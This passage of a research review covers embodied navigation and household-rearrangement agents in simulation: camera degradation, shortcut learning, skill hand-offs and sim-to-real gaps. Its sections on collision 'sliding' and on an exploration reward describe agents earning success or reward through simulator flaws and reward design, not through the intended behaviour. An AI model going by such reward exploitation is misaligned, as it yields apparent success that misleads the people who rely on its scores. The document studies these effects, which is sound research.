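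| Test condition | Point-goal, colour camera | Point-goal, colour and depth | Object-goal, colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99 | 99 | 31 |
| Low light | 94 | 99 | 11 |
| Out-of-focus camera | 76 | 99 | 5 |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 34 | 99 | 7 |
| Drift to one side when moving forward | 96 | 93 | 30 |
| Left or right turns stop working | 21 | 21 | 4 |

Dirt on the lens cut the point-goal agent's successes by two-thirds, and its results on the normal test in unseen apartments gave no sign of this weakness. The depth images stayed clean throughout, so the middle column shows how much an undamaged second sensor helps, not whether depth cameras are robust.

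In the last row, the policies mostly failed even though the task was still possible. An agent that can't turn left by 30° can turn right eleven times instead, but the policies had never needed to do this.

A degraded camera impaired the decision to stop mainly in object-goal navigation. A point-goal agent receives its position relative to the goal, so it can tell when it has arrived even if the image is poor. An object-goal agent has to recognise the object, and with poor images it more often stopped too early or failed to stop when it was close enough.

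To see how much this mattered, Chattopadhyay and colleagues ended each episode automatically as soon as the goal was in range. Object-goal success rose by 7 points under normal conditions and by 14 points, from about 5% to 18%, with blur and drift together. That is still far below the 38% the agent reached with automatic stopping under normal conditions, so blur and drift also impaired the agent's search for the goal.

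Randomly cropping, shifting and recolouring the training images did not reliably help. It raised point-goal success with a blurred camera from 76% to 81%, but lowered it with a dirty lens from 34% to 24%. Another 166,000 steps of rewarded training with the dirty lens raised success to 92%.

### Sliding in later research

Researchers knew early on that turning off sliding would stop agents from exploiting it. Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) turned it off for this reason in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*. But Habitat still enabled sliding by default, and the setting continued to affect published comparisons.

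Monaci and colleagues found a clear example in image-goal navigation, where an agent has to reach the place shown in a photograph. A small network trained only by reinforcement learning had a reported success rate of 92%, close to the 94% of a larger network that had first learned to compare images, but its code allowed sliding and the larger network's did not. When Monaci and colleagues trained and tested both designs under each setting, the small one scored 83.6% with sliding and 31.7% without, while the larger one scored 90.5% and 81.7%. Agents trained with sliding also learned to compare images less well.

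Agents that follow natural-language route instructions have the same weakness. In *Revealing and Bridging the Physical Executability Gap in Vision-Language Navigation*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed only the collision rule and reran three recent systems on the same episodes. Without sliding, success fell from 57.1% to 30.3% for StreamVLN, from 58.0% to 24.8% for JanusVLN, and from 65.3% to 51.5% for DualVLN. The change also reversed the ranking of StreamVLN and JanusVLN. The drops are not an exact count of fake successes, because a blocked step also changes everything the agent sees afterwards.

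*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) found drops of 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points across six published agents. With sliding on, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the agents' successful episodes included at least one collision.

To test why the agents failed, they also added a guard that checks the depth images and the agent's recent movements before each forward step. If a collision looks likely, the guard turns the agent towards a clear path, moves it one step and returns control to the unchanged policy. With sliding off, this raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points in the five agents tested. Much of the lost success therefore came from agents that could find their way but got stuck on obstacles.

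He and colleagues instead trained DualVLN to avoid collisions using feedback from a simulator without sliding. On a real four-legged robot, the retrained version reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of 60 trials, compared with 33 of 60 for the original. This is encouraging, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

New simulators still include sliding. *Image2Sim* (2026) describes one that supports it as "physically plausible" behavior and also checks whether agents are stuck.

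### When a cruder simulator transfers better

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Sim2Real* that less realistic physics in training gave better real-world results for point-goal navigation with legged robots. They trained some policies in simulation that modelled the forces on each leg, and others in a cruder simulation that moved the whole robot directly to its next position. On a real Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, the policies from the cruder simulation succeeded in all 15 trials. Policies trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% of trials if they came from Habitat, and in about two-thirds if they came from iGibson, another simulator.

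Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The crude simulator ran much faster, so policies trained in it got about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. Policies trained with detailed physics also overfitted to the details of that simulation. For one robot, success fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when a policy trained with Habitat's detailed physics was tested with iGibson's.

This is compatible with the sliding result. The crude simulator left out leg forces, which the policy didn't need because Spot's built-in controller handles them, but it kept the robot in place whenever a move would have caused a collision. Truong and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands, and they expect skills such as dexterous manipulation to need detailed physics.

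Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide a counterexample in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. They moved instruction-following agents from Habitat to a simulator with walking robots that could stumble and fall, and the agents succeeded about a third less often. For a simulated humanoid in unseen buildings, one type of agent succeeded 18.8% of the time with realistic walking in its training data and 13.5% without it. The body's movements mattered to the policy because they shook the camera and could end the episode. But the test was also a simulation with the same walking controller, which favored the agent trained on it, whereas Spot's trials took place in a real lobby.

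Results on real robots vary a lot between buildings. Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning*, ran the same Habitat-trained agent in a French castle and a modern office. In the castle, it succeeded in 73% of simulated episodes and 100% of real ones. In the office, it succeeded in 100% of simulated episodes and 50% of real ones. Each figure is based on ten or eleven episodes.

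In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) report that an object-search system succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials on a Spot robot, compared with 53.9% in Habitat. A conventional planner steered the robot around obstacles, so learned sliding could not explain the gap. One problem was that the sensors missed glass walls, and an operator twice had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through one.

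Researchers now use the correlation coefficient well beyond navigation. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) includes it among the field's evaluation metrics, and *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success at picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but much less certain because there were fewer real trials.

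## Habitat: agents that search for objects by the wrong cues

An object-goal agent receives only an object's name, such as "fridge", and has to work out where to look in an unfamiliar home. Good searchers use regularities, such as fridges usually being in kitchens, so when they see a worktop they have reason to look for a fridge nearby.

Training doesn't distinguish useful regularities from accidental ones. *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation* (Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers, 2024) gives the example of a simulator in which every kitchen has a tiled floor. An agent trained there could search for tiles, and would do well until it entered a home whose kitchen had floorboards. Useful regularities also fail sometimes, as when someone leaves a pillow in the kitchen, but they hold in most homes.

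### Searching for a wall colour

Hoftijzer and colleagues tested for this kind of shortcut by giving each type of room its own wall colour. They used AI2-THOR, a simulator in which researchers can change any surface, rather than Habitat. They chose houses with one kitchen, one living room and one bedroom from ProcTHOR-10k, a set of 10,000 computer-generated homes for AI2-THOR, and painted the kitchens red, the living rooms blue and the bedrooms green. They also made all objects of the same kind identical and removed windows and wall decorations. Each house contained nine possible targets, three in each room. The kitchen had a fridge, a kettle and an apple.

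The agent, EmbCLIP, was among the best at the time. It processes camera images with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in 20 of these houses and tested it in five new layouts, with 1,080 episodes per condition. Only the wall colours differed between conditions.

Some changes were neutral and others deceptive. If the target is a bed, a neutral change paints the bedroom blue and leaves no green room in the house. A deceptive change also paints the living room or the kitchen green.

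With the training colours, the agent succeeded in 68% of episodes. Repainting only the target's room cut success to 30% and SPL from 0.39 to 0.13, even though no other room had the learned colour. Deceptive changes reduced performance further, and one of them reduced it more than several neutral changes combined.

The lengths of the failed searches are better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in success, which might only mean that the image encoder handled unfamiliar combinations of walls and furniture poorly. After neutral changes, the agent explored much of the house before failing, but its episodes were shorter after deceptive changes. In one example, it went straight to a green living room, ended the episode when it saw the sofa and never searched the bedroom. A general problem with unfamiliar rooms wouldn't explain why moving the green paint made the agent stop sooner.

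The agent followed the colour wherever the researchers moved it, but it still found the object in 30% of episodes when no room had the learned colour. The colour seems to have determined where the agent searched, while the agent could still recognise the target and approach it, so it may not have learned the wrong goal.

### Removing the cue without repainting

Hoftijzer and colleagues then tried to remove the shortcut without changing the houses. CLIP turns both images and texts into vectors, and it places a picture close to its description. The difference between the vectors for "a blue wall" and "a green wall" should therefore approximate the effect of repainting a wall. At each training step, they added one of these differences to the image vector:

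$$I' = I + \alpha\,(T_i - T_j)$$

Here I is the vector for the camera image, T_i and T_j are the vectors for two different wall colours, and α sets the strength of the change. Three colours give six possible differences, and the program picked one at random each time. The apparent wall colour then no longer predicted the room, so the agent had to rely on other cues.

This method needed a variant of EmbCLIP that passes on the whole image vector. The variant was weaker than standard EmbCLIP even before the method was applied, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows.

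| Agent | Success with training colours | Success with the target's room repainted |
|---|---|---|
| Main EmbCLIP agent | 68% | 30% |
| Variant without augmentation | 45% | 14% |
| Variant with augmentation | 39% | 30% |

The augmentation more than doubled success after repainting but lowered it by six points when the colours stayed the same. Some drop is expected, since wall colour was a useful cue in the training houses. A bigger limitation is that someone has to name the misleading cue in advance. Hoftijzer and colleagues acknowledge that randomising the paint would probably have solved this simple case, and that they deliberately kept the training set small.

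### From painted rooms to scanned homes

Most of Habitat's homes are scans of real buildings, which are much harder to repaint. Real homes are also unlikely to link colour and room type so perfectly, so the size of the drop does not carry over to Habitat. But Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, trained an agent of much the same design in Habitat, again with a CLIP encoder and reinforcement learning.

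One study tested which synthetic homes best prepare an agent for scanned ones. An agent trained on 10,000 ProcTHOR houses succeeded in 80.7% of episodes in new ProcTHOR houses but only 12.5% in scanned homes. Another agent, trained on 122 homes from the study's own dataset, which are mostly re-creations of real houses, succeeded in 19.2% of episodes in the scanned homes. Increasing the number of ProcTHOR houses from 122 to 10,000 had raised success in scanned homes by only about three percentage points. This fits the warning by Geirhos and colleagues that adding more data of the same kind preserves its biases.

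The re-created houses look more realistic than ProcTHOR's, and the objects in them stand next to each other in more realistic combinations. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, their object groupings scored 0.40 against the scanned homes, compared with 0.14 for ProcTHOR. Either difference could explain the result, so the experiment doesn't identify which cues failed. Further training on scanned homes removed the gap, and both agents then succeeded about 48% of the time.

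### Agents that see the goal and walk past it

A worse-looking failure occurs when the agent has already found the object. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents in Habitat to find 21 kinds of object in scanned buildings. A method that had nearly solved point-goal navigation succeeded in only 6% of these episodes, largely because the agent now had to search. Ye and colleagues therefore added a reward for covering new ground. They divided each building into 2.5-metre cells and paid the agent at every step:

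$$r_{\text{explore}} = 0.25 \times \frac{0.995^{\,t}}{v}$$

where t is the number of steps since the episode began and v is the number of steps the agent has spent in its current cell. Finding the object earned 2.5, and each step cost 0.0001. With this reward and some extra prediction tasks, success on the Habitat challenge's test set reached 24.5%, up from a previous best of 17.9%.

To study the remaining failures, the researchers gave the agent the true label of every object in view, instead of labels predicted by a vision model. They ran 300 episodes and sorted the 125 failures by hand. In what they called "commitment" failures, the agent saw the goal, approached it and then passed it, usually early in an episode.

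The reward offers a simpler explanation than goal drift for why the agent walks away from the goal. At the start of an episode, walking straight through a new cell takes ten steps and earns about 0.7. Training discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so delaying the goal by ten steps lowers the value of its reward by only about 0.24. The agent therefore earns more by exploring first, if it comes back later. Here the reward encouraged the agent to walk away, whereas the sliding agents of the previous section had a sound reward and a faulty simulator.

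That doesn't explain why the agent didn't come back. Ye and colleagues trained simple linear models on the agent's internal state, but these could only roughly recover how much of the goal it had seen so far. The agent may have left because exploring earned reward, then failed to return because it had partly forgotten the object.

Ye and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second policy, sharing most of the same network, learned from the success reward alone and took over for the last part of training. Commitment failures became rare, which supports the reward-based explanation. But total failures rose from 125 to 151, because the agent explored less and often quit with no goal in sight. They attribute the quitting to small errors in the agent's estimate of future reward. In a difficult episode the true value is close to zero, so a small error can push the estimate below zero and make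 stopping look better than continuing.

The same agents could tilt the camera, and they learned to spend most steps looking at the floor, although looking ahead would have shown them more. The researchers suggest that the floor's simple, steady image made it easier for the agents to remember other things. This habit suited their training, which used true object labels. With predicted labels, which were especially poor for views of the floor, the agents turned back and forth erratically.

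### Separating perception from search

Testing an agent with true labels also shows how many of its failures come from perception. Ye and colleagues' agent succeeded in 58.0% of validation episodes with true labels and 30.8% with predicted ones. *Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to two winners of the Habitat object-goal challenge. SemExp, the 2020 winner, maps the home and marks the objects it has recognised. The 2021 winner was Ye and colleagues' agent, tested in the version with the second policy. The table gives the percentage of failures due to each cause.

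| Cause of failure | SemExp | Ye and colleagues' agent, predicted labels | Ye and colleagues' agent, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took another object for the goal | 47.7 | 35.3 | 1.4 |
| Missed a goal in view | 2.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Went round in loops | 10.8 | 14.7 | 22.2 |
| Got trapped by obstacles | 10.8 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| Explored steadily but found nothing | 8.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Goal on another floor | 12.6 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
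| Other, including quitting at random | 7.2 | 21.9 | 41.7 |

An agent that stops at a sofa when asked for a bed might have mistaken the sofa for a bed, or it might be pursuing sofas. The first row nearly rules out the second explanation for this agent, because true labels would not have stopped it from pursuing the wrong kind of object. With true labels, this agent's shares in the last five rows rise, partly because the total number of failures is smaller.

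Agents often mistake another object for the goal because every step gives them a chance to do so. Luo and colleagues give the example of a goal 100 steps away, where a false alarm in any of the first 99 ends the episode. If the vision model were wrong in 1% of images, independently each time, the agent would complete those 99 steps without a false alarm only 37% of the time. Real errors tend to come in runs, so this figure is only a rough guide.

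Luo and colleagues also tested whether SemExp used its labelled map to decide where to search. It succeeded 56.5% of the time with true labels, compared with 54.7% when they shuffled the labels on the map and 55.0% when they instead gave the exploration planner the wrong object to look for, such as a toilet instead of a table. The true labels helped SemExp recognise the target but hardly affected its search. This differs from the failure of the wall-colour agent, which relied too heavily on one regularity.

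They then built an agent, Stubborn, with an even simpler search rule. It heads for one corner of the area around it until it can find no way forward, then tries the next corner clockwise. With the same aids for avoiding obstacles, it brought the target into clear view in 67% of episodes, compared with 58% for SemExp. Its success rate on the challenge's test set was 23.7%, the same as the 2021 winner's, even though it didn't know where objects are usually found, such as fridges in kitchens.

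Khanna, Mao and colleagues reviewed 100 failures of a later agent, which had trained on their synthetic homes and then on scans:

- In 33, the agent left part of the home unexplored, often because it kept going round the same area.
- In 19, it stopped at the wrong object, for example a green toy instead of a plant.
- In 14, the goal was on another floor.
- In 13, it saw the object clearly but did not go to it.
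- In 8, it stopped a few centimetres too far away.
- In 6, it confused similar categories, such as an armchair and a sofa.
- In another 6, it reached a correct object that the dataset had failed to label.

At least a quarter of these failures were therefore errors of perception, and nearly half were failures of search. The 13 cases in which the agent ignored a visible object are harder to classify. Khanna, Mao and colleagues call them recognition failures, but Ye and colleagues saw agents ignore a goal that was correctly labelled in their input. Only rerunning the agent with true labels would show how many of the 13 were due to perception.

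Newer agents succeed much more often. *HoloNav-0* (2026) reports 55.3% success in the Matterport3D buildings that Ye and colleagues used. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026), which builds on a general vision-language model, reports 51.6% in the same buildings and 81.1% on HM3D, a newer set of scanned homes.

### Asking for something new

HM3D's standard object-goal task has only six target categories, such as bed and TV, so agents can learn each one from thousands of examples. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test with 379 categories. *EffiNav* (2026) points out that these include pairs that require careful attention to wording, such as "table lamp" and "lamp table".

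The test has three parts, all set in the same 36 homes, none of which appear in training. The agent searches for categories it trained on in the first part, near-synonyms such as "sofa" for "couch" in the second, and categories unlike any in training in the third. Because the homes are the same, differences in success between the parts come mainly from the objects and their names.

Yokoyama and colleagues trained their best purely learned policy with DAgger, to imitate an expert that explored systematically and took the shortest path to a target once one was near. They then refined the policy with reinforcement learning. The table gives its success rate alone and with a separate object detector. With the detector, the learned policy explored until the detector found the target, and then a point-goal policy took over.

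| | Trained categories | Near-synonyms | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 41.3% | 29.4% | 18.3% |
| With the detector | 38.5% | 39.0% | 37.1% |

Without the detector, success on new categories was less than half that on trained ones. In the researchers' breakdown of outcomes, cases in which the policy saw the goal but ignored it rose from 2.6% with trained categories to 16.8% with new ones. Cases in which it came close enough to succeed, then left and stopped elsewhere, rose from 2.2% to 17.8%. Failures to bring the goal into view changed little.

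The agent left the right object because it couldn't connect an unfamiliar word to the object in front of it, though an observer might conclude that it had abandoned its goal. The policy could still explore well enough, since adding the detector removed nearly all the loss in performance. This recovery doesn't prove that the complete system can handle new objects, because the detector had been trained on many more categories, perhaps including these.

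The choice of demonstrations also affected success. With plain behavior cloning, policies succeeded on trained categories 11.1% of the time when the expert explored and 5.1% when it took the shortest path throughout. A shortest-path expert walks directly to an object that may be several rooms away, and when the object is out of view, nothing in the policy's observations explains the route. With the exploring expert, DAgger raised success to 18.1% before any reinforcement learning.

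On new categories, *RetroNav* (2026) lists 62.5% success for AstraNav-Memory, a 2025 system, and 40.8% for another system, MTU3D. These scores are not directly comparable. According to *SuperNav* (2026), MTU3D's code requires the agent to get within 0.25 m of a suitable viewpoint and stops giving it new decisions after 500 actions. AstraNav-Memory's code allows 1 m and 2,000 actions. Other settings vary less. For example, *RTNav* (2026) turns off sliding in all its object-goal tests.

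*HoloNav-0* (2026) reports the highest success on new categories among the systems it compares, 2.7 points above ABot-N0. Some of the test episodes may be faulty. *StopWatch* (2026) therefore uses only episodes that pass an audit, and scores agents on them twice, once under the official rules and once under corrected rules.

### Several goals in one episode

All these tests end after one object. In *GOAT-Bench*, Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues gave agents five to ten goals in succession in the same home. Each goal is a category name, a description such as "the white book on the coffee table", or a photograph. The agent has 500 actions for each goal. It receives the next goal whether or not it succeeded, and starts that search where the previous one ended.

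Success held up or improved along the sequence of goals, whereas it should have fallen if errors compounded from one goal to the next. For an agent that built an explicit map, success stayed roughly level, while SPL rose from 12.4% on the first goal to 18.7% on the third and then levelled off. A single network trained by reinforcement learning did poorly overall, but its success rose from 10.6% to 20.0% along the sequence.

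Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues erased the agents' memory after every goal to measure its effect. The mapping agent's SPL fell from 17.6% to 9.4%, and its success from 26.4% to 21.2%. The single network's success fell only from 16.8% to 14.9%, so memory probably explains little of its improvement along the sequence. This network often kept exploring when asked to find an object it had already seen. Perception was again a major obstacle, as the mapping agent's success on new categories rose from 24.9% to 54.3% when it was given true object labels.

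Scores have since risen sharply. For 2025, *RetroNav* lists AstraNav-Memory at 62.7% on this benchmark, and another system from that year, 3D-Mem, reached 69.1% on a subset of 278 goals. The best 2026 result is 83.7%, reported in *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its software lets a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, control the agent without navigation training. The software starts a new conversation for each goal but keeps a map and written records of earlier searches. Before the agent stops, a separate session of the model checks whether the agent has found the object.

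Even this system completed every goal in only 36.9% of sequences. Sequences averaged 7.4 goals, and the system had an 83.7% chance of success on each, so it would have completed about 27% of sequences if failures were independent. The failures therefore cluster in certain sequences. Some homes may be harder than others, but one failed search may also make the next more likely to fail. The overall score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

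Zhao and colleagues warn that if the checking session wrongly accepts an object, the mistake can enter the notes that later searches rely on. They also tested how notes affect a stuck agent that starts a new conversation partway through a search. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the success rate was 72.9% when the note from the previous conversation was empty and 68.5% when the note came from a different task. It was 81.5% with a structured note listing where the agent had searched, what it had ruled out and what it had not yet tried. An ordinary summary of the same length reached only 73.2%, so much of the benefit came from what the note recorded.

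Carrying all earlier information forward in one conversation did not help either. Without the map and records, Opus 5 succeeded 58.9% of the time when each goal had its own conversation and 54.9% when one conversation covered the whole sequence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and observations may compete with the current task. That would be a mild form of goal drift, but confirming it would require evidence that the agent headed for earlier goals.

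## Habitat: tidying a home with unfamiliar objects and furniture

In Habitat 2.0's tasks, the robot already has every object's coordinates, so it doesn't need to search. It still has to drive up to the furniture and reach past other objects without hitting them, several times in a row.

Szot and colleagues set three tasks. In TidyHouse, the robot moves five objects between open surfaces such as tables and counters. In PrepareGroceries, it takes two objects out of an open fridge and puts another one in. In SetTable, the hardest, it moves a bowl from a closed drawer to the table, puts a piece of fruit from a closed fridge in the bowl, and closes the drawer and the fridge. If each pick, place, opening and closing counts as one interaction, the tasks take ten, six and eight interactions.

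They compared three designs:

- A single learned policy turns camera images, joint positions and coordinates directly into movements. It learns the whole task by reinforcement learning.
- A skill chain uses a planning program that knows the correct order of steps. The program calls separately trained policies for navigating, picking, placing, opening and closing.
- Sense-plan-act, the classical approach in robotics, uses the same planning program but picks and places without learning. The robot builds a 3D map from its depth camera, searches for an arm pose that reaches the object without touching anything else, plans a path to that pose and follows it. This version still used the learned navigation skill, and it couldn't open drawers or fridges, so it did not attempt SetTable.

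### New objects and new furniture

Before the long tasks, Szot and colleagues tested how well the skill of picking up one object carries over to unfamiliar surroundings. The robot stands in front of a piece of furniture with several objects on it. It has 200 steps to pick up the right one and return its arm to a resting position. It fails if it picks up the wrong object or presses too hard against things.

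The learned policy trained for 100 million steps with nine objects, mostly boxes and cans, on seven pieces of furniture. The tests introduced new objects (an apple, an orange, a mug and a sponge), new furniture (a TV stand, a set of shelves and an armchair) and 20 new arrangements of the apartment. Szot and colleagues ran the classical planner on the same tests, along with a privileged version that was given the exact shape of everything in the scene and moved the arm perfectly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

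| | Training conditions | New layouts | New objects | New furniture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 91.7 | 86.3 | 74.7 | 52.7 |
| Classical planner | 70.2 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| Privileged planner | 77.0 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 60.7 |

The learned policy lost 39 points on the new furniture, but this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because the new furniture must also be harder to work with. The planners lost 10 and 16 points on it, although they had no training set for it to differ from. The shelves and the armchair leave little room for the arm, and even the privileged planner, which had no trouble with perception or movement, struggled there.

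If the difficulty of the furniture reduced the policy's performance as much as the planners', unfamiliarity could explain the remaining 23 to 29 points of the policy's loss. This estimate is rough because tight spaces may affect the two quite differently. The planner rejects any arm pose that touches something, whereas the policy can brush against a shelf as long as the total force stays below the limit.

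The 17-point loss on new objects is easier to interpret because both planners did about as well with new objects as with old ones. Szot and colleagues attribute the loss to the objects' unfamiliar appearance and the new obstacles they form.

A better control for the furniture would be to train a second policy on the TV stand, shelves and armchair for just as long. Unfamiliarity would explain the original policy's whole loss if the second policy succeeded about 90% of the time, while difficulty would explain it if the success rate was only about 53%. Even the first result wouldn't prove a shortcut, since a policy can do badly on new furniture without following any particular misleading cue. To test for a shortcut, researchers could change a training table to the height of the TV stand and leave the arm as much room as before. If the hand kept going to the old height, the policy would have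 learned the height of the table instead of using the object's coordinates.

Another experiment suggests that the policy needs little visual input. Szot and colleagues trained policies without a camera, and they still succeeded 78% of the time in new layouts with familiar furniture and objects. A blind policy receives the target's coordinates and the position of its own arm, and it feels its way forward slowly enough to avoid hard collisions. It broke the force limit twice as often as the sighted policies and picked the wrong object three times as often. Running it on the new furniture would be an easy additional control, because unfamiliar images can't affect a policy that receives none.

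### Where one skill ends and the next begins

The single policy did very badly on the long tasks. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement*, Gu, Chaplot and colleagues (2022) trained an improved version that carried objects to the right place but never learned to let go of them. They suggest this was because releasing comes last and every earlier stage requires the robot to hold on. Even when they forced the gripper open at the end, the policy completed only 1.8% of tasks.

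Skill chains did better but suffered from what Szot and colleagues call the hand-off problem, where one skill ends in a state the next can't start from. The robot may park where its arm can't reach, open a drawer only partway, or knock over something it will need later.

The training settings made bad hand-offs likely. The pick skill was trained from a chosen spot on the floor, with the robot's position varied by about 10 cm and its heading by about 17°. The navigation skill counted as successful if the robot stopped within 30 cm and 29° of its target. The robot could therefore meet the navigation criterion but stop where the pick skill had never been trained. This starting-state mismatch can set off the growth of errors that the T²ε bound describes.

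To measure the effect of navigation, Szot and colleagues replaced the learned navigation skill with a perfect one. The chains then did better, but their success still declined gradually as the number of interactions increased, even in TidyHouse. Szot and colleagues call this compounding error, although a constant risk of failure at each step would also produce a gradual decline.

Gu and colleagues report that success on the complete tasks was close to zero in the original experiments. Some of these failures were unavoidable because the episodes were impossible. Later versions of the apartments and of the program that places the objects removed most of the impossible episodes.

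### Letting the base move

Gu and colleagues state the condition for a good hand-off as

$$E_k \subseteq S_{k+1}$$

where E is the set of states in which skill k may end and S is the set of states from which the next skill can succeed. In the earlier chains, the robot's base stayed still while the arm picked or placed, so S was small.

Their remedy was to let the base move during these skills too. A robot that has parked slightly too far away can then drive closer while it reaches. The pick and place skills practised from any free position within 2 m of the target. The navigation skill no longer had to reach a single spot, since any of these positions would do. Its reward at each step was

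$$r_t = (d_{t-1} - d_t) + 2.5\,s_t - \min(0.001\,C_t,\ 0.2) - 0.002$$

where d is the travel distance to the nearest acceptable position, s is 1 when the robot stops at one facing the right way and 0 otherwise, and C is the force of any collision in newtons. The table gives average success on the three complete tasks, in per cent. "Known layouts" had the large furniture in familiar places but new positions for objects.

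| Design | Known layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fixed base, one navigation target | 57.4 | 31.1 |
| Fixed base, one target, collision penalty | 65.2 | 44.6 |
| Moving base, one target | 64.9 | 36.2 |
| Moving base, one target, collision penalty | 67.9 | 49.2 |
| Moving base, region of targets, collision penalty | 71.2 | 55.0 |

The full method gained 24 points over the fixed-base chain in new layouts. Adding only the collision penalty raised the fixed-base chain from 31.1% to 44.6%, more than half of that gain. A robot that bumps into things while driving may, for example, push the fridge shut before it can put anything inside. The wider start and end regions account for roughly the other 10 points, so they helped less than the 24-point gain suggests.

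Widening the start region without letting the base move lowered picking success in TidyHouse from 95% to 45%, because objects were out of reach from many of the new starting positions. Even with a moving base, extending the region's radius from 2 m to 4 m lowered overall success in new layouts from 55.0% to 38.9%.

In one episode, navigation left the robots between two drawers. The fixed-base robot opened the wrong drawer, while the robot with a moving base opened the one containing the bowl. Both had the same target, although someone watching only the fixed-base robot might conclude that it was pursuing the wrong goal.

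### Length is not the main difficulty

In *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025) give results on each task for their own controller, which they tuned by hand instead of training, and for Gu and colleagues' method. The fourth column below shows the constant success rate per interaction that would produce the result in the third.

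| Task | Interactions | Gu and colleagues' full-task success | Equivalent rate per interaction | Hand-tuned controller's full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 10 | 71% | 96.6% | 72.5% |
| PrepareGroceries | 6 | 64% | 92.8% | 77% |
| SetTable | 8 | 29% | 85.7% | 50% |

TidyHouse requires the most interactions, yet the learned skills succeed at it most often. Their failures therefore depend more on the type of interaction than on the number. Drawers and fridges are the likely causes, since TidyHouse has neither.

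The hand-tuned controller also moves the base and arm together, and it tries a different direction of approach when a pick or place fails. Its results show that methods without learning need not perform as poorly as the classical planner did in Habitat 2.0. But unlike the learned skills, the controller received a floor map and the state of every door and drawer.

### What the magnetic gripper left out

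All these experiments used Habitat 2.0's simplified grasping, in which objects snap into the gripper. Shukla, Tao and Su (2024), in *ManiSkill-HAB*, rebuilt the three tasks in a simulator where the robot has to physically grasp objects. They also placed the robot directly at each work position, with some random variation, so bad navigation could not cause failures.

Their published success rates for the separate skills allow a rough calculation for SetTable in the training layouts, treating the failures as independent:

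| Stage completed, with all earlier ones | Expected success |
|---|---|
| Drawer open | 85% |
| Bowl picked up | 69% |
| Bowl on the table | 50% |
| Drawer closed | 45% |
| Fridge open | 37% |
| Apple picked up | 30% |
| Apple on the table | 22% |
| Fridge closed | 19% |

The real chains did worse than such calculations predict. In PrepareGroceries, success dropped sharply at the second pick from the fridge, and Shukla and colleagues conclude that the first pick had disturbed the objects around it. This drop is better evidence of compounding than a gradual decline would be, because the same skill did worse after the robot's earlier actions had changed the scene.

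Most of the skills trained by reinforcement learning did about as well in new layouts as in the training ones. The exception was closing the fridge, where success fell from 87% to zero. In the new layouts, the fridge door opened against a wall, so the arm couldn't reach the handle. The snapping gripper had hidden this problem. Closing the door may not be impossible, since another type of policy managed it in 0.1% of trials. But testing in new homes had again made the task harder as well as less familiar.

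Realistic grasping also makes the choice of object matter more. The robot can hold a cracker box only across its narrowest side. In new TidyHouse layouts, a policy trained only on this box picked it up 73% of the time, compared with 34% for a policy trained on all nine objects. Habitat 2.0's 17-point loss on new objects probably understates the difficulty of handling them, because its robot never had to work out how to hold them.

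Recent work on these tasks often reports skills one at a time. *MobileWAM* (2026) evaluates seven SetTable skills separately, which leaves out the hand-offs between them. *MM-ABC* (2026) lists results for π0, a widely used VLA, which opened the fridge in 90.5% of trials but picked up the apple or the bowl in only 26.6%. Its average over the seven skills was 59.1%, but multiplying the seven rates together gives about 1%. *MoPA* (2026) reports the highest average skill success among the systems it compares on all three tasks. How much a better average helps with a whole chore depends on the weakest skills and on the hand-offs.

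### Unfamiliar objects in a real apartment

In *HomeRobot*, Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues (2023) removed the coordinates and added a real robot. The robot receives an instruction such as "move the cup from the table to the sofa", and has to find the cup, pick it up, find the sofa and put the cup there. They call this task open-vocabulary mobile manipulation because the instruction can name objects that were not in the training data.

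In simulation, the robot worked in homes it had not trained in, and every object it had to move was new, some from familiar categories and others from new ones. The real-world test took place in a three-room apartment with a Stretch, a one-armed wheeled robot that costs about $25,000. It used objects from five familiar categories, including cups and bowls, and three new ones: a Rubik's cube, a toy drill and a lemon. Each system had 20 attempts.

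The table gives success in per cent. Each stage counts only if the robot had completed all earlier ones.

| | Found object | Picked it up | Found destination | Placed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, learned skills, true object labels | 66.6 | 61.1 | 50.9 | 14.8 |
| Simulation, learned skills, object detector | 21.7 | 10.2 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Real apartment, learned skills | 70 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
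| Real apartment, hand-written rules | 70 | 35 | 30 | 15 |

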